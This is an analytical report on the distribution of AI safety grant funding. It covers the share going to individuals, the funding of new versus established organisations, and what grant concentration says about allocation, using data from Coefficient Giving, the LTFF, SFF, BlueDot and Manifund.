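Repeat grants can matter more. Epoch's new grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, so the earlier support was less than $34 million. If a longer period included all of that support, Epoch's total could approach $102 million. Redwood's earlier grants were small compared with its new one. Longterm Wiki combines four of them, worth $9.42 million in total, into a single entry, which doesn't affect totals by recipient but makes the typical grant look larger than it was.

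The change in leading recipients between 2025 and 2026 is partly a result of how Coefficient records its grants. FAR.AI, BlueDot and MATS all received multi-year grants in 2025, so they may not have needed to ask for another large one in 2026. If the known grants are spread evenly over their terms, FAR.AI receives about $12.9 million a year, MATS $11.8 million and BlueDot $8.5 million. Redwood receives $35 million a year, and Epoch receives $23 million from its new grant. Coefficient hasn't published the length of Resolution's grant, but Resolution would still receive the most per year of the six unless its grant covers more than about four and a half years.

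## How much goes to individuals rather than organisations?

Individuals receive most of the grants in AI safety but very little of the money. In 2025, grants that public records tie to one person made up about 1% of the field's giving. Including the stipends and small grants that institutions pass on to individuals raises the share to somewhere between 1.5% and 7%. The range is wide mainly because fellowships publish little about what they pay.

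### Three ways to pay one researcher

A researcher who needs $80,000 to work independently for a year could be funded in three ways, which can appear differently in grant lists even if her work and income are the same. A fund can pay her directly and list a grant to a person. It can pay a fiscal sponsor, in which case the list may show her name, the sponsor's name or both. Or she can join a fellowship that pays her a stipend, and the funder's list will show only a large grant to the fellowship.

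Most grant money ends up as somebody's pay, so a rule for counting individuals also has to keep ordinary salaries out. This one has three classes:

- **Direct:** an itemised grant that pays a person, or a few people with no organisation behind them.
- **Sponsored:** an itemised grant for a named person's work, with a charity as the payee.
- **Passed on:** money that an institution receives and then pays to people outside its own staff, where no public list gives the individual amounts.

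Everything else counts as money for organisations. The condition about amounts prevents a dollar from being counted in two classes. For example, BlueDot's grants count as direct because BlueDot reports them itself, even if some of the money came from Coefficient.

Some grants are still hard to classify as individual or organisational. The LTFF gave the researcher Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, while MIRI paid the other half. The fund also paid $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's tuition at Stanford, so a grant to an individual became income for a university. In February 2022 it gave $200,000 to three people building a forecasting platform, Manifold Markets, which they later turned into a company. That grant counts as going to individuals if the analyst classifies recipients by their status at the time of the award.

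For small grants, the share going to individuals depends heavily on whether we count the payee or the person being funded. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who managed the LTFF, highlighted seven of its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, worth $360,000 in total. Only 28% of that money was paid directly to individuals. But the charity Ashgro received $121,575 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and FAR.AI administered $40,000 for two researchers to prepare their work for academic publication. Counting those two sponsored grants as going to individuals raises the share to 72%. The remaining grant went to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that wanted the money for 1.25 full-time jobs, which is close to funding individuals.

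### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

For years the LTFF was the main place for individuals to apply for funding. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. Some of the grants were for work on biosecurity or forecasting. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so adding the two funders' totals would count some dollars twice.

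The average per person was higher than the average per grant, because some people received more than one. Logan Smith, who worked on interpretability, received $40,000 every six months for two years. Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher, was awarded five grants with published amounts from 2020 onwards, totalling $427,000. Of that, $115,000 was for a team of five, and the fund had not yet paid the largest grant, a one-year stipend of $220,000.

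Stipends also aren't directly comparable with salaries. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, used industry pay minus 30% as a guide. He thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. With that adjustment, a stipend of $100,000 is worth about as much as a salary of $71,000 to $83,000.

The LTFF also funded organisations, giving $316,000 to SERI MATS, the training programme that became MATS Research, and smaller sums to others for workshops. Individuals and informal teams received 83% of the money from eight grants that Bergal and colleagues discussed at length. Together with the 72% from the later report, this suggests a share of 70–85% for the whole fund, but that estimate could easily be off because managers chose which grants to write about.

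The fund then shrank. It paid out about $9.1 million a year in the first of these periods and $5.9 million a year in the second. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, totalling $1.16 million. Manifund found that the public database and the fund's own payout chart agree exactly for that year, so late publication can't explain the drop. The average grant rose to about $58,000, so the number of people the fund supported fell faster than the money.

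In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced that they were closing it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, including that grants to individuals were among those that created the most legal complexity for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which housed the fund. The outgoing lead described "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities".

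This is good evidence that paying individuals takes a charity more effort per dollar, but weaker evidence about why the fund closed. According to the same post, most of the grants caused no such trouble, other funders had started similar programmes, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable.

About $0.9 million of the remaining money went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from individuals at any time. EA Funds expects most of the fund's grants to be below $150,000 and doesn't plan any above about $1 million. It still seems to favour organisations, because it thinks the field already has plenty of courses and fellowships for developing people but far too few organisations that could use new money. Many of the individuals it funds may therefore be founders. None of the fund's grants were public by 1 November 2026.

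### Grantees without names

Individuals have more reason than organisations to keep their funding private, so these lists have gaps. Of the LTFF's grantees between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 asked that their grants not be reported publicly. They received $1.41 million, or 12% of the money, at an average of $27,000 each.

In the following 11 months, 13 grantees who received $530,000 asked the fund not to report their grants, and another 25 who received $790,000 asked it to publish theirs without a name. Together they received a quarter of the money. The anonymous grants are less of a problem for an analysis than the unreported ones, because the fund still publishes their amount and purpose. An analyst can tell that a $17,000 top-up stipend for research on biotechnology security went to one person, but can't match that person to another grant. Someone with two anonymous grants therefore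 looks like two small recipients.

Linchuan Zhang, the later report's main author, had grown slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants. The fund had intended them for cases involving sensitive personal circumstances or dangerous information, but he suspected that some people wanted them only because they found public funding annoying. At least one other manager disagreed. The Transformative AI Fund will leave private grants out of its database but include them in its aggregate reports, which would at least correct the totals.

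### The newer small-grant programmes

The 1,276 grants BlueDot made up to 1 November 2026 averaged about $7,200. The programme grew quickly. When BlueDot raised the limit for a rapid grant to $10,000, it had given out only $50,000 in such grants. The limit is now $20,000. BlueDot's *Grants* reports a total of about $11.9 million across 1,473 grants from all programmes by late November, including $1.5 million in seed grants for new projects and organisations.

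Most of these grants go to people, but few could support anyone for long. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* lists living costs as a permitted use, alongside computing, venues and travel. The average rapid grant, roughly $3,000, covers a few weeks of modest living costs or a conference trip. Career transition grants replace a salary. BlueDot reported 84 of them in late November, down from 95 at the start of the month. It may have moved some to its new programme for journalists and other media creators, which has 11 grants. Both main programmes also cover biosecurity.

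Manifund distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of roughly $42,000 each. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provided $2.77 million of that through 28 grants.

Manifund's pages list projects, and a title such as "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models" doesn't show whether one person or a team is behind it. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* allows a rough split of one part of the money, the roughly $2.0 million that regrantors gave in 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026. Nine well-identified organisations received 49% of that amount, led by Forethought with $365,000. Four grants for career support or a few months of full-time work account for about 5%. The rest went to projects that could be run by either individuals or organisations.

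About three-quarters of the 146 grants were for $10,000 or less, so the list looks like that of a fund for individuals and tiny projects. But even regrantors who set out to fund individuals sometimes funded organisations instead. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, though he noted that he had meant the money for "individuals working on scheming research" (scheming means an AI system covertly pursuing its own goals).

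The 33 grants in grantmaking.ai's $1 million round averaged about $30,000. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* invited individuals to apply and didn't require a legal entity. Manifund paid out the grants, so its total may already include this money.

### Grants against dollars

The gap between the number of grants and the amount of money is easiest to see with the 2026 lists side by side.

| | Grants in 2026 | Money | Average |
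|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, two AI-related lists | 88 | $286.9 million | $3.3 million |
| SFF Main Round | 115 | $63.1 million | $549,000 |
| BlueDot, to 1 November | 1,249 | $9.1 million | $7,300 |
| Manifund, to 1 November | About 167 projects | $7.05 million | $42,000 |
| LTFF, payout chart | 18 | $1.5 million | $84,000 |

BlueDot made about three-quarters of these grants with 2.5% of the money. Coefficient's main AI fund lists 75 grants for the year, and BlueDot made about 17 times as many with about 4% as much money. The 4% figure is an overestimate because Coefficient's list omits several of its biggest grants.

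Someone could therefore use the same table to describe the field as mostly funding individuals or as hardly funding them at all. The number of grants is a reasonable guide to how many people get some help, but a very poor guide to how many can afford to work full-time, because a hundred rapid grants cost about as much as five career transition grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is an exception to the pattern. Four entries in its 2025 table are built around one researcher:

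| Entry | Amount | Payee |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | MIRI and Ashgro, half each |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | Good Forever Foundation |

SFF's four grants to individual researchers total $1.283 million, which is 3.7% of the round's funding and 4.5% of its entries. The two shares are close because the average grant to these researchers was almost as large as the average grant to an organisation. All four grants went through charities, so counting only direct grants would put the individual share at zero.

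The 3.7% depends on which recipients count as individuals. It includes Eisenstat's "program", which may employ other people, and without it the share is 2.0%. The share would be 5.3% if it also included AI Lab Watch, which may be a one-person project, and a Cornell laboratory named after its professor.

### What institutions pass on

Coefficient has also funded individuals, but it groups them in its records. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* is a single entry of $7,486,651 for people pursuing careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks, with grants from 2022 to 2025. Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* listed the same entry at $6,725,013. Open Philanthropy recorded another $4.9 million for early-career individuals as one grant, and called the amount an estimate because tuition costs and exchange rates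 could change.

Like the lump-sum estimates in Trace, the $7.5 million entry belongs in the totals but not in a ranking of recipients. It doesn't specify how many people it covers, so it can't be used to calculate a median or a Gini coefficient either.

Coefficient handed this programme to BlueDot in September 2026, along with a grant to support it. Career changers who would once have been part of Coefficient's bundled entry will now appear on BlueDot's list, if they are listed at all. In the funder's records, the money appears as support for an institution. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists $25.6 million for BlueDot in the same way. A drop in Coefficient's grants to individuals after that date would partly reflect this transfer.

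FAR.AI also passes money on. According to its page *Grantmaking*, Open Philanthropy provided $12 million for a programme that supports academics and independent researchers, whom experts have to nominate. The page names four of them, at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich, but doesn't give amounts. Universities usually receive such grants themselves and spend part of them on students and equipment. It is debatable whether this counts as money for individuals, because the programme chose particular researchers but probably didn't pay their salaries.

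Fellowships pass some of the money granted to organisations on to individuals. Part of Coefficient's $23.6 million grant to MATS supports the fellows, and part pays for staff, offices and other programme costs, but the grant record doesn't separate the two. Some former fellows later appear on other grant lists, with small grants to continue their research.

### A range for the whole field

The table below puts these pieces together for 2025. It counts multi-year grants in full, as the funders' totals do.

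| Money for individuals, 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| SFF | $0.7 million | $1.8 million |
| Manifund | $0.3 million | $3.0 million |
| Coefficient's career grants | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| **Narrow definition: direct and sponsored** | **$2.6 million** | **$7.9 million** |
| MATS fellows | $5.9 million | $17.7 million |
| FAR.AI's grants to researchers | $0 | $12.0 million |
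| **Wide definition: also passed on** | **$8.5 million** | **$37.6 million** |

Funders with known totals gave about $566 million that year. Individuals therefore received 0.5–1.4% of the money under the narrow definition and 1.5–6.6% under the wide one.

The narrow range is based mostly on actual records. The Manifund estimate is the least certain part. Its low figure uses the 5% share of regrantors' money that clearly went to individuals, while its high figure assumes that half of all the money did. For Coefficient, the low figure is how much its bundled entry grew between April and June 2025, and the high figure is the entry's yearly average.

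The wide range is closer to guesswork. It assumes that between a quarter and three-quarters of the MATS grant reaches fellows, and nothing published supports a tighter figure. The upper end also treats FAR.AI's $12 million as if Open Philanthropy had awarded it all in 2025 and it had all gone to individuals. However, the table lowers the estimate by leaving out many smaller fellowships and Halcyon Futures, an incubator that offers career transition grants of up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 career transitions. A figure of 3% or 4% seems more likely than either extreme.

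For 2026, the same approach gives roughly $8 million to $20 million under the narrow definition, or 0.4–1.1% of the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give. Of BlueDot's grants, the low figure includes only those for career transitions, while the high figure includes all except seed grants. Both figures assume that SFF's individual share is the same as in 2025. The number of individuals with a grant probably rose more than tenfold in a year, but their share of the money hardly changed because the grants were small and the largest funders also grew.

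Two funders could change the 2026 result. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September, with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. The fund aims to back people rather than set projects, but it hasn't published its grant sizes. Lightcone Commons expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, which was open to individuals, but it hadn't published a list of grantees by 1 November. Every 10% of that round that goes to individuals would raise their share by about a quarter of a percentage point, so if half the round went to them, the top of the narrow range would double to about 2.3%.

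## Do new organisations get less than established ones?

New organisations have received some of the field's biggest grants, including the largest that Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety. It's much harder to tell whether a typical new organisation does worse than an established one, because the grant lists don't include recipients' ages or rejected applicants. An analyst has to look up when each recipient was founded, and many have several possible founding dates.

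### Choosing a founding date

An organisation's age can be measured from the start of its work, its incorporation, the ruling that made it tax-exempt, or its first recorded grant. These dates can be years apart, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, is an extreme case.

| What the analyst dates | Year | Age in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong website | Before 2015 | Over 10 |
| The team that revived it | 2017 | 8 |
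| The name Lightcone Infrastructure | 2021 | 4 |
| The corporation | 2022 | 3 |
| The corporation's own programmes | 2024 | 1 |

The 2017 date comes from the founder's post announcing Lightcone Infrastructure. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, dates the new name to 2021 and describes a website already in decline by 2015. The last two dates come from the organisation's 2024 tax return, as republished on the site Siviq. The corporation had $50 in assets at the start of that year because the team had been working as a sponsored project of another charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. Lightcone could therefore count as new, middle-aged or old, depending on the date used.

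The date a group started its work is usually the best one for studying whether funders support new groups, but it is also the hardest to find because organisations change their names and what they do. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, also gives 2000 as the year of formation, while the history of AI safety on LessWrong gives 2005. MIRI is over ten years old by any of these dates, but it switched from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, so much of the work that donors supported in 2025 was new.

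Incorporation dates are easier to collect, since American charities put the year on their tax returns. But they make projects that began under a sponsor look younger than they are, and projects that never leave their sponsor have no incorporation date. A search for an organisation's usual name could also miss its tax return. The AI Futures Project, for example, filed its 2024 return as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc, according to Siviq.

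With a three-year cutoff for new organisations, the classification of Coefficient's $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI in September 2025 depends on how the group's age is measured. FAR.AI's page *We are committed to transparency* explains that the group spent most of 2022 as a sponsored project and incorporated that October. At the time of the grant, it was just under three years old by incorporation and just over three by the start of its work.

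Tax-exempt rulings are less useful. Holdings' *Far Ai Inc*, an entry in an online charity directory, dates FAR.AI's ruling to November 2020, nearly two years before the organisation incorporated. The tax number matches, so the directory's date is probably wrong. Many recipients have no American ruling. The payees in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 table include companies such as Augur LLC and Seldon Labs, and European bodies such as Stichting Legal Safety Lab.

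The first recorded grant is the only one of these dates that an analyst can get from the grant lists. Using it makes old organisations look young, because no recipient can appear in a list before the funder existed. SFF started in 2019, so even MIRI would look no more than six years old in its 2025 records. A group that worked for four years without funding would look brand new when it got its first grant.

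University centres raise a different problem, since the payee is usually the university. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in Cambridge in 2016, but the university is about 800 years old. SFF's 2025 table includes $582,000 for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, a laboratory at Cornell and a research group in Toronto. Dating these teams by payee would put all of that money in the oldest age group, even if they had formed the year before.

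### The ten largest entries in one round

The ten largest entries in SFF's 2025 round total $12.96 million. In the table below, each entry's age is 2025 minus the year its work started.

| Entry | Amount | Start of work | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2.04 million | 2024 | Under three |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.64 million | Undated | — |
| MIRI | $1.61 million | 2000 | Over ten |
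| SecureDNA | $1.50 million | Undated | — |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31 million | 2017 | Three to ten |
| Palisade Research | $1.13 million | About 2024 | Under three |
| RAND's technology and security centre | $1.02 million | Undated | — |
| PIBBSS | $1.01 million | 2021 | Three to ten |
| FAR.AI | $0.92 million | 2022 | Three to ten |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $0.78 million | Undated | — |

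Some of these dates are firmer than others. PIBBSS introduced its fellowship in December 2021, according to an index of LessWrong posts, and its announcement scheduled the fellowship for summer 2022. Either date puts PIBBSS in the middle group. The LessWrong history places Palisade in a wave of specialist organisations around 2024, but Palisade would still be under three years old if it began in 2023.

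Organisations under three years old received at least 24% of the $12.96 million. The four undated entries account for 38% of the money, so the share could be as high as 63% if all four were that young.

We can narrow the range by guessing that the AI Policy Institute and RAND's centre were under three years old, and that SecureDNA and Tarbell were between three and ten. The AI Policy Institute still used a fiscal sponsor in 2025 and had received far less from SFF's main round the year before, but this is weak evidence that it was new, because some projects keep a sponsor for many years. The guesses for the other three are no better supported, so the lower rows of the next table are only illustrations.

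| How the ten are dated | Under three | Three to ten | Over ten | Undated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known dates only | 24% | 25% | 12% | 38% |
| Known dates, RAND by its parent | 24% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| With the guesses | 45% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| With the guesses, RAND by its parent | 37% | 43% | 20% | 0% |
| With the guesses, Lightcone from 2024 | 55% | 33% | 12% | 0% |

The RAND Corporation has been an independent nonprofit since 1948, so dating the centre by its parent moves $1.02 million into the oldest group and raises that group's share from 12% to 20%. When the guesses are included, it also lowers the youngest group's share from 45% to 37%. The parent's date makes sense for asking whether new institutions can raise money, since the centre could rely on RAND's name and administration from its first day, but the centre's own date is better for asking about new teams.

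A new organisation could still reach SFF's top ten. The largest recommendation of the round went to the AI Futures Project, which had formed only the year before. SFF recommended nine times the $226,188 that the project spent in 2024.

These percentages don't apply to the whole round. The ten entries were listed for their size and hold only 38% of its money. If new groups mostly receive small grants, the other 78 entries probably include many more of them. An analyst would need founding dates for those recipients too before comparing typical grants to new and old organisations.

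### New organisations with very large grants

Resolution was about a month old when it announced its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), a report from a technology news site, dates the nonprofit to June 2026 and the announcement to early July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Only $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Even the firm part would be the largest grant that Coefficient has named for 2026.

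But Resolution's founders were experienced. Its launch post, published under its first name, Sequent, describes a team drawn from Timaeus and the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, had been the institute's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Timaeus began in August 2023, so even counting from then, Resolution was just under three years old when it announced the grant. The grant shows that a funder will trust experienced people with a new organisation, but it is much weaker evidence about the prospects of unknown researchers starting one.

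The founders planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and expected one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones. They also acknowledged that their hiring would make it harder for others to start new groups, because experienced researchers who could help are scarce and Resolution would be recruiting the same people. The launch post suggested regranting as one way to offset the advantage of large organisations, and the grant includes a small budget for it.

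Coefficient has made very large grants to young organisations. OpenAI was little more than a year old when it received its grant in 2017, and CSET, the policy centre at Georgetown, started with its 2019 grant. Dating CSET by the university's founding would wrongly classify it as an established organisation.

Established grantees are growing too. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider how they could spend more, for example on computing and higher salaries. Redwood was founded in 2021, and Epoch had received four years of support before its 2026 grant. The four AI grants that Coefficient named in its September 2026 statement total about $308 million, and 55% of that is for two new organisations, Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Without Resolution, the new organisations' share is 7%, so their share can depend almost entirely on one grant.

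Staff shortages may also favour existing grantees. Coefficient says a shortage of staff is the main limit on its giving, and doubling the budget of a group its grantmakers already know is probably quicker than investigating ten new ones. But Resolution's six weeks show that a new organisation can also move fast when the funder knows its founders.

### Programmes for founders

Coefficient is trying to get more organisations started. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders, lists initiatives that the funder would like someone to take on. It comes with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Manifund gives three funding stages:

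- pre-seed, from $200,000 to $2 million
- seed, from $2 million to $20 million
- scale, from $20 million to $200 million or more

Tailwind launched in September 2026, so most of its effect on the grant lists will come later. Its smallest grants are nearly five times Manifund's average per project. BlueDot's seed grants run from $20,000 to $200,000, so the largest are about the size of Tailwind's smallest. The incubator Halcyon Futures offers nonprofits up to $3 million to start. A new organisation could in principle move from one of these programmes to the next, but none has published the fraction of applicants it funds.

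People disagree about what holds new organisations back. Coefficient thinks the main constraint is a shortage of talented founders, and paying a bounty for them fits that view. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the established funders are best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks, while many early projects are too small for them or unknown to them. Its authors were building a platform to fill this gap, so they had a reason to stress it. Both views could be right, since there may be too few people able to run a $20 million institute and too little money for people who need $30,000 to test an idea.

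### Counting how many organisations start

Halcyon reports that it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have raised $500 million in follow-on funding. That is an average of about $17 million each, but a few of them could have raised nearly all of the money. The total also covers cybersecurity and biosecurity, and it may include investments in companies as well as donations. Halcyon doesn't say how many have closed.

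The LessWrong history's broader count records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven in 2025. Many were interpretability or AI security groups with one to five people. Some were startups that raised money from investors, so more new organisations don't necessarily mean more grants to them.

According to the history, the record year partly reflects the data collection, which covered recent years in far more detail than 2005 to 2015. A small group that ran from 2012 to 2014 could easily be missing, while a similar group from 2024 still has a website.

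The newest organisations may also be missing. The history includes 31 foundings from 2024 to June 2026, with 24 in 2024 and seven in 2025, so it has none from the first half of 2026, although Resolution started then. New groups often work for months before announcing themselves, so the drop in 2025 is poor evidence that fewer people were founding organisations that year.

### Applicants who leave no trace

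Grant lists leave out new organisations that received no grant. An analyst who averages the grants of the young organisations on such a list will therefore overestimate how much new organisations get, an error known as survivorship bias.

The missing group seems to be large, judging by the few programmes that publish application numbers. The grantmaking.ai round funded only 6% of applications. According to Manifund's account, reviewers endorsed 91 applications and screened out 143. The round funded about a third as many projects as reviewers had endorsed. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small programme for research on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. These figures aren't success rates for new organisations, because both programmes were open to individuals and neither reported how long the applicant organisations had existed.

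SFF also filters applications before its Recommenders evaluate them. An applicant can guarantee a place in a round by winning a Speculation Grant, and SFF says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Almost every group the Recommenders considered had therefore already persuaded someone to fund it. Even a full list of evaluated applications would leave out many of the groups that sought funding and didn't get it.

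Closed projects can also be hard to date. Their old grants usually stay on the funder's list, but their websites, the easiest place to find a founding date, may disappear. An analyst who drops every recipient without a date will therefore be most likely to drop short-lived organisations. The LessWrong history records eight closures or changes of direction since 2024, compared with 31 foundings. Small groups rarely announce that they have stopped, so the true number of closures is probably higher.

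An organisation usually reaches its tenth year only if donors have kept supporting it, and by then donors have ten years of work to judge. If established applicants succeed more often than new ones, funders may be favouring familiar names or responding to better evidence, and comparing success rates by age can't show which.

### Share of money and chance of a grant

New organisations can receive most of the money even when nearly all of them are turned down. Suppose 200 new organisations apply to a fund and ten get $2 million each, while 20 established ones apply and 16 get $1 million each.

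| | New | Established |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 20 |
| Funded | 10 | 16 |
| Chance of a grant | 5% | 80% |
| Average grant | $2 million | $1 million |
| Total | $20 million | $16 million |
| Share of the money | 56% | 44% |
| Average per applicant | $100,000 | $800,000 |

The total for each group is the number of applicants, multiplied by their chance of a grant and by the average grant. New organisations receive more than half the money because many of them apply and the successful ones get large grants, but an established applicant can expect eight times as much as a new one.

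The average can mislead too. If one of the ten new organisations received $15.5 million and the other nine $500,000 each, the new organisations would still receive 56% of the money, but their median grant would be half the size of an established organisation's. A year in which Coefficient funds Resolution could look much like this.

Grant lists can show what share of the money goes to new organisations, once someone has looked up when each recipient was founded. Estimating a new organisation's chance of getting a grant requires a list of new organisations that doesn't come from the grants themselves. One source is incubators such as Catalyze Impact, which named the eleven organisations in its winter 2024–25 London programme and reported that a number of them had already received initial funding. An analyst could look for all eleven in the grant lists after one, two and three years, and count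 those with no grant as zeros. The result would probably overstate the chances of new organisations in general, since Catalyze had already chosen these teams and introduced them to funders. Company and charity registers would give a less selective starting list, though they would still miss projects that never incorporated.

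## What do the figures say about how well the money is distributed?

Grants can be concentrated because of good decisions or bad ones. Money is badly distributed if some of it would do more good elsewhere, and a list of grants doesn't contain the information needed to judge that. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, a 2018 article on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that 10% of funded investigators get 40% of the project money, and argues that such an imbalance harms research even if nobody is biased. That may be true, but it depends on an extra dollar achieving less in a rich laboratory than in a poor one, which the 40% figure doesn't measure.

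Suppose a funder gives $5 million to one recipient, $500,000 each to four others and $50,000 each to ten more. The largest recipient receives two-thirds of the $7.5 million, and the ten smallest together receive 7%. At least four explanations fit these numbers, and several could be true at once.

### Four explanations for one skewed table

Grants may differ partly because recipients differ in size. If the largest recipient employs 50 people, the middle four employ five each, and the ten smallest are individuals who work for half the year, every grant comes to $100,000 per full-time worker. An analyst could check this with budgets and staff numbers. Size isn't the whole explanation, because grants aren't always a similar fraction of the recipient's budget. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended giving the AI Futures Project nine times its previous annual spending.

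One useful tool here is the Theil index, a measure of inequality that Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021), in *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant*, applied to NIH money. With n recipients, y for a recipient's grant and μ for the mean grant, it is

T = (1/n) × the sum over all recipients of (y/μ) × ln(y/μ)

The index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. For the fifteen recipients above, T is 1.38, and when they are grouped by staff numbers, all of it is between groups because the grants within each group are equal. If most of the inequality were among organisations of similar size, budgets would explain little of it. But even if budgets explained all of it, the differences in budgets would still need explaining, because an organisation's budget is largely the result of earlier grants.

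Funders may also judge a few recipients to be much better than the rest. Testing this requires their ratings of all applicants, including those they turned down. Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) draw value curves that would allow part of this test. If a Recommender's money is well spent by their own standards, the last dollar given to each recipient has about the same value, and a dollar given to an unfunded applicant would not have more. This has to be checked separately for each Recommender because, as SFF explained after a 2023 round, the software takes turns distributing their recommendations. Ratings show only what funders believed, so finding out whether they were right also requires results.

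A third possibility is that investigating a grant takes similar staff time whatever its size, so small grants take more staff time per dollar. Records of the hours spent on each application, successful or not, would provide evidence for or against this. A funder with this constraint would reject small applicants that it rated highly per dollar, whereas a funder that preferred the large recipients would have rated the small ones lower.

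Finally, large recipients may pass money on. The three largest known recipients of Coefficient's AI money in 2025 were FAR.AI, BlueDot and MATS, and all three support people outside their own staff. A list of their outgoing grants and stipends would show how much of the skew remained among final recipients. This explanation works less well for 2026, when the largest grants that Coefficient named went to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, which mainly do research themselves. Even when organisations pass money on, they choose who gets it, so funding decisions stay concentrated.

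### The cost of investigating a grant

Suppose a grantmaker spends 40 hours investigating any grant, works 1,600 hours a year and costs the funder $100 an hour.

| | $50,000 grant | $5 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of staff time | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost as a share of the grant | 8% | 0.08% |
| Money given per hour of work | $1,250 | $125,000 |
| Money one grantmaker can give in a year | $2 million | $200 million |

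To give away $200 million in grants of $50,000, the funder would need 100 grantmakers instead of one.

To justify this, small grants must do more good per dollar than large ones, and how much more depends on what the funder is short of. If it can easily hire more grantmakers, small grants need to do only about 8% more good per dollar to cover the extra cost. If it can't hire anyone and its unspent money is worthless, they need to do 100 times as much.

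Most funders are in between. Suppose a dollar kept until next year will do 90% as much good as a dollar in the large grant now. The large grant then gains 10 cents per dollar over waiting, or $500,000 on its $5 million. To gain as much, the small grant has to do about 11 times as much good per dollar as the large one.

Real funders can also spend less time on small applications. If each of BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants had taken 40 hours, the work would have kept nearly 30 grantmakers busy for a year and cost more in staff time than the grants were worth, so BlueDot almost certainly spent far less time on each. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) named three reviewers for the platform's first round, which allowed about a month for applications and decisions. If each reviewer had spent 160 hours on the 581 applications, each application would have received about 50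 minutes. Quick reviews make small grants affordable but probably lead to more mistakes.

There is some direct evidence that limited evaluation time affects who gets funded. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications to the blog Astral Codex Ten's grants programme, which isn't limited to AI safety. It says the programme turned down some great ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. Other reasons were conflicts of interest and a lack of money, and it doesn't give a number for each. In AI safety, *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes grants of $5,000 to $50,000 as often hard for large funders to evaluate cost-effectively.

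### A funder that chose the slower grants

Coefficient has been doing more to create new grantees, which means identifying a gap in the field, recruiting a founder and helping the project start. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, explained the change in May 2026 while trying to recruit more grantmakers. Creating grantees takes far more staff time per dollar than answering proposals or renewing grants, and a funder short of grantmakers could save time by mostly renewing large grants. But many important gaps had attracted no good applications, so Coefficient closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work.

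Coefficient evidently thinks the new grantees are worth the extra hours, but they needn't be small. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to give away more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Over 1,600 hours, $30 million is $750,000 for every 40 hours, which leaves little time for requests of $50,000. Closing the open call also removed one way for unknown people to make such requests. A funder can therefore start more new organisations while becoming harder for people it hasn't sought out to reach.

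Another critic doubted that the field needs many more grantmakers, estimating that it had about 1,400 workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. Many of those workers are at companies or in government and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the estimate of 1,400 was probably too low, and that a better comparison would use the number of people who could work in the field if funded. That number is unknown, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many grantmakers the field needs.

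### Why good organisations still have gaps

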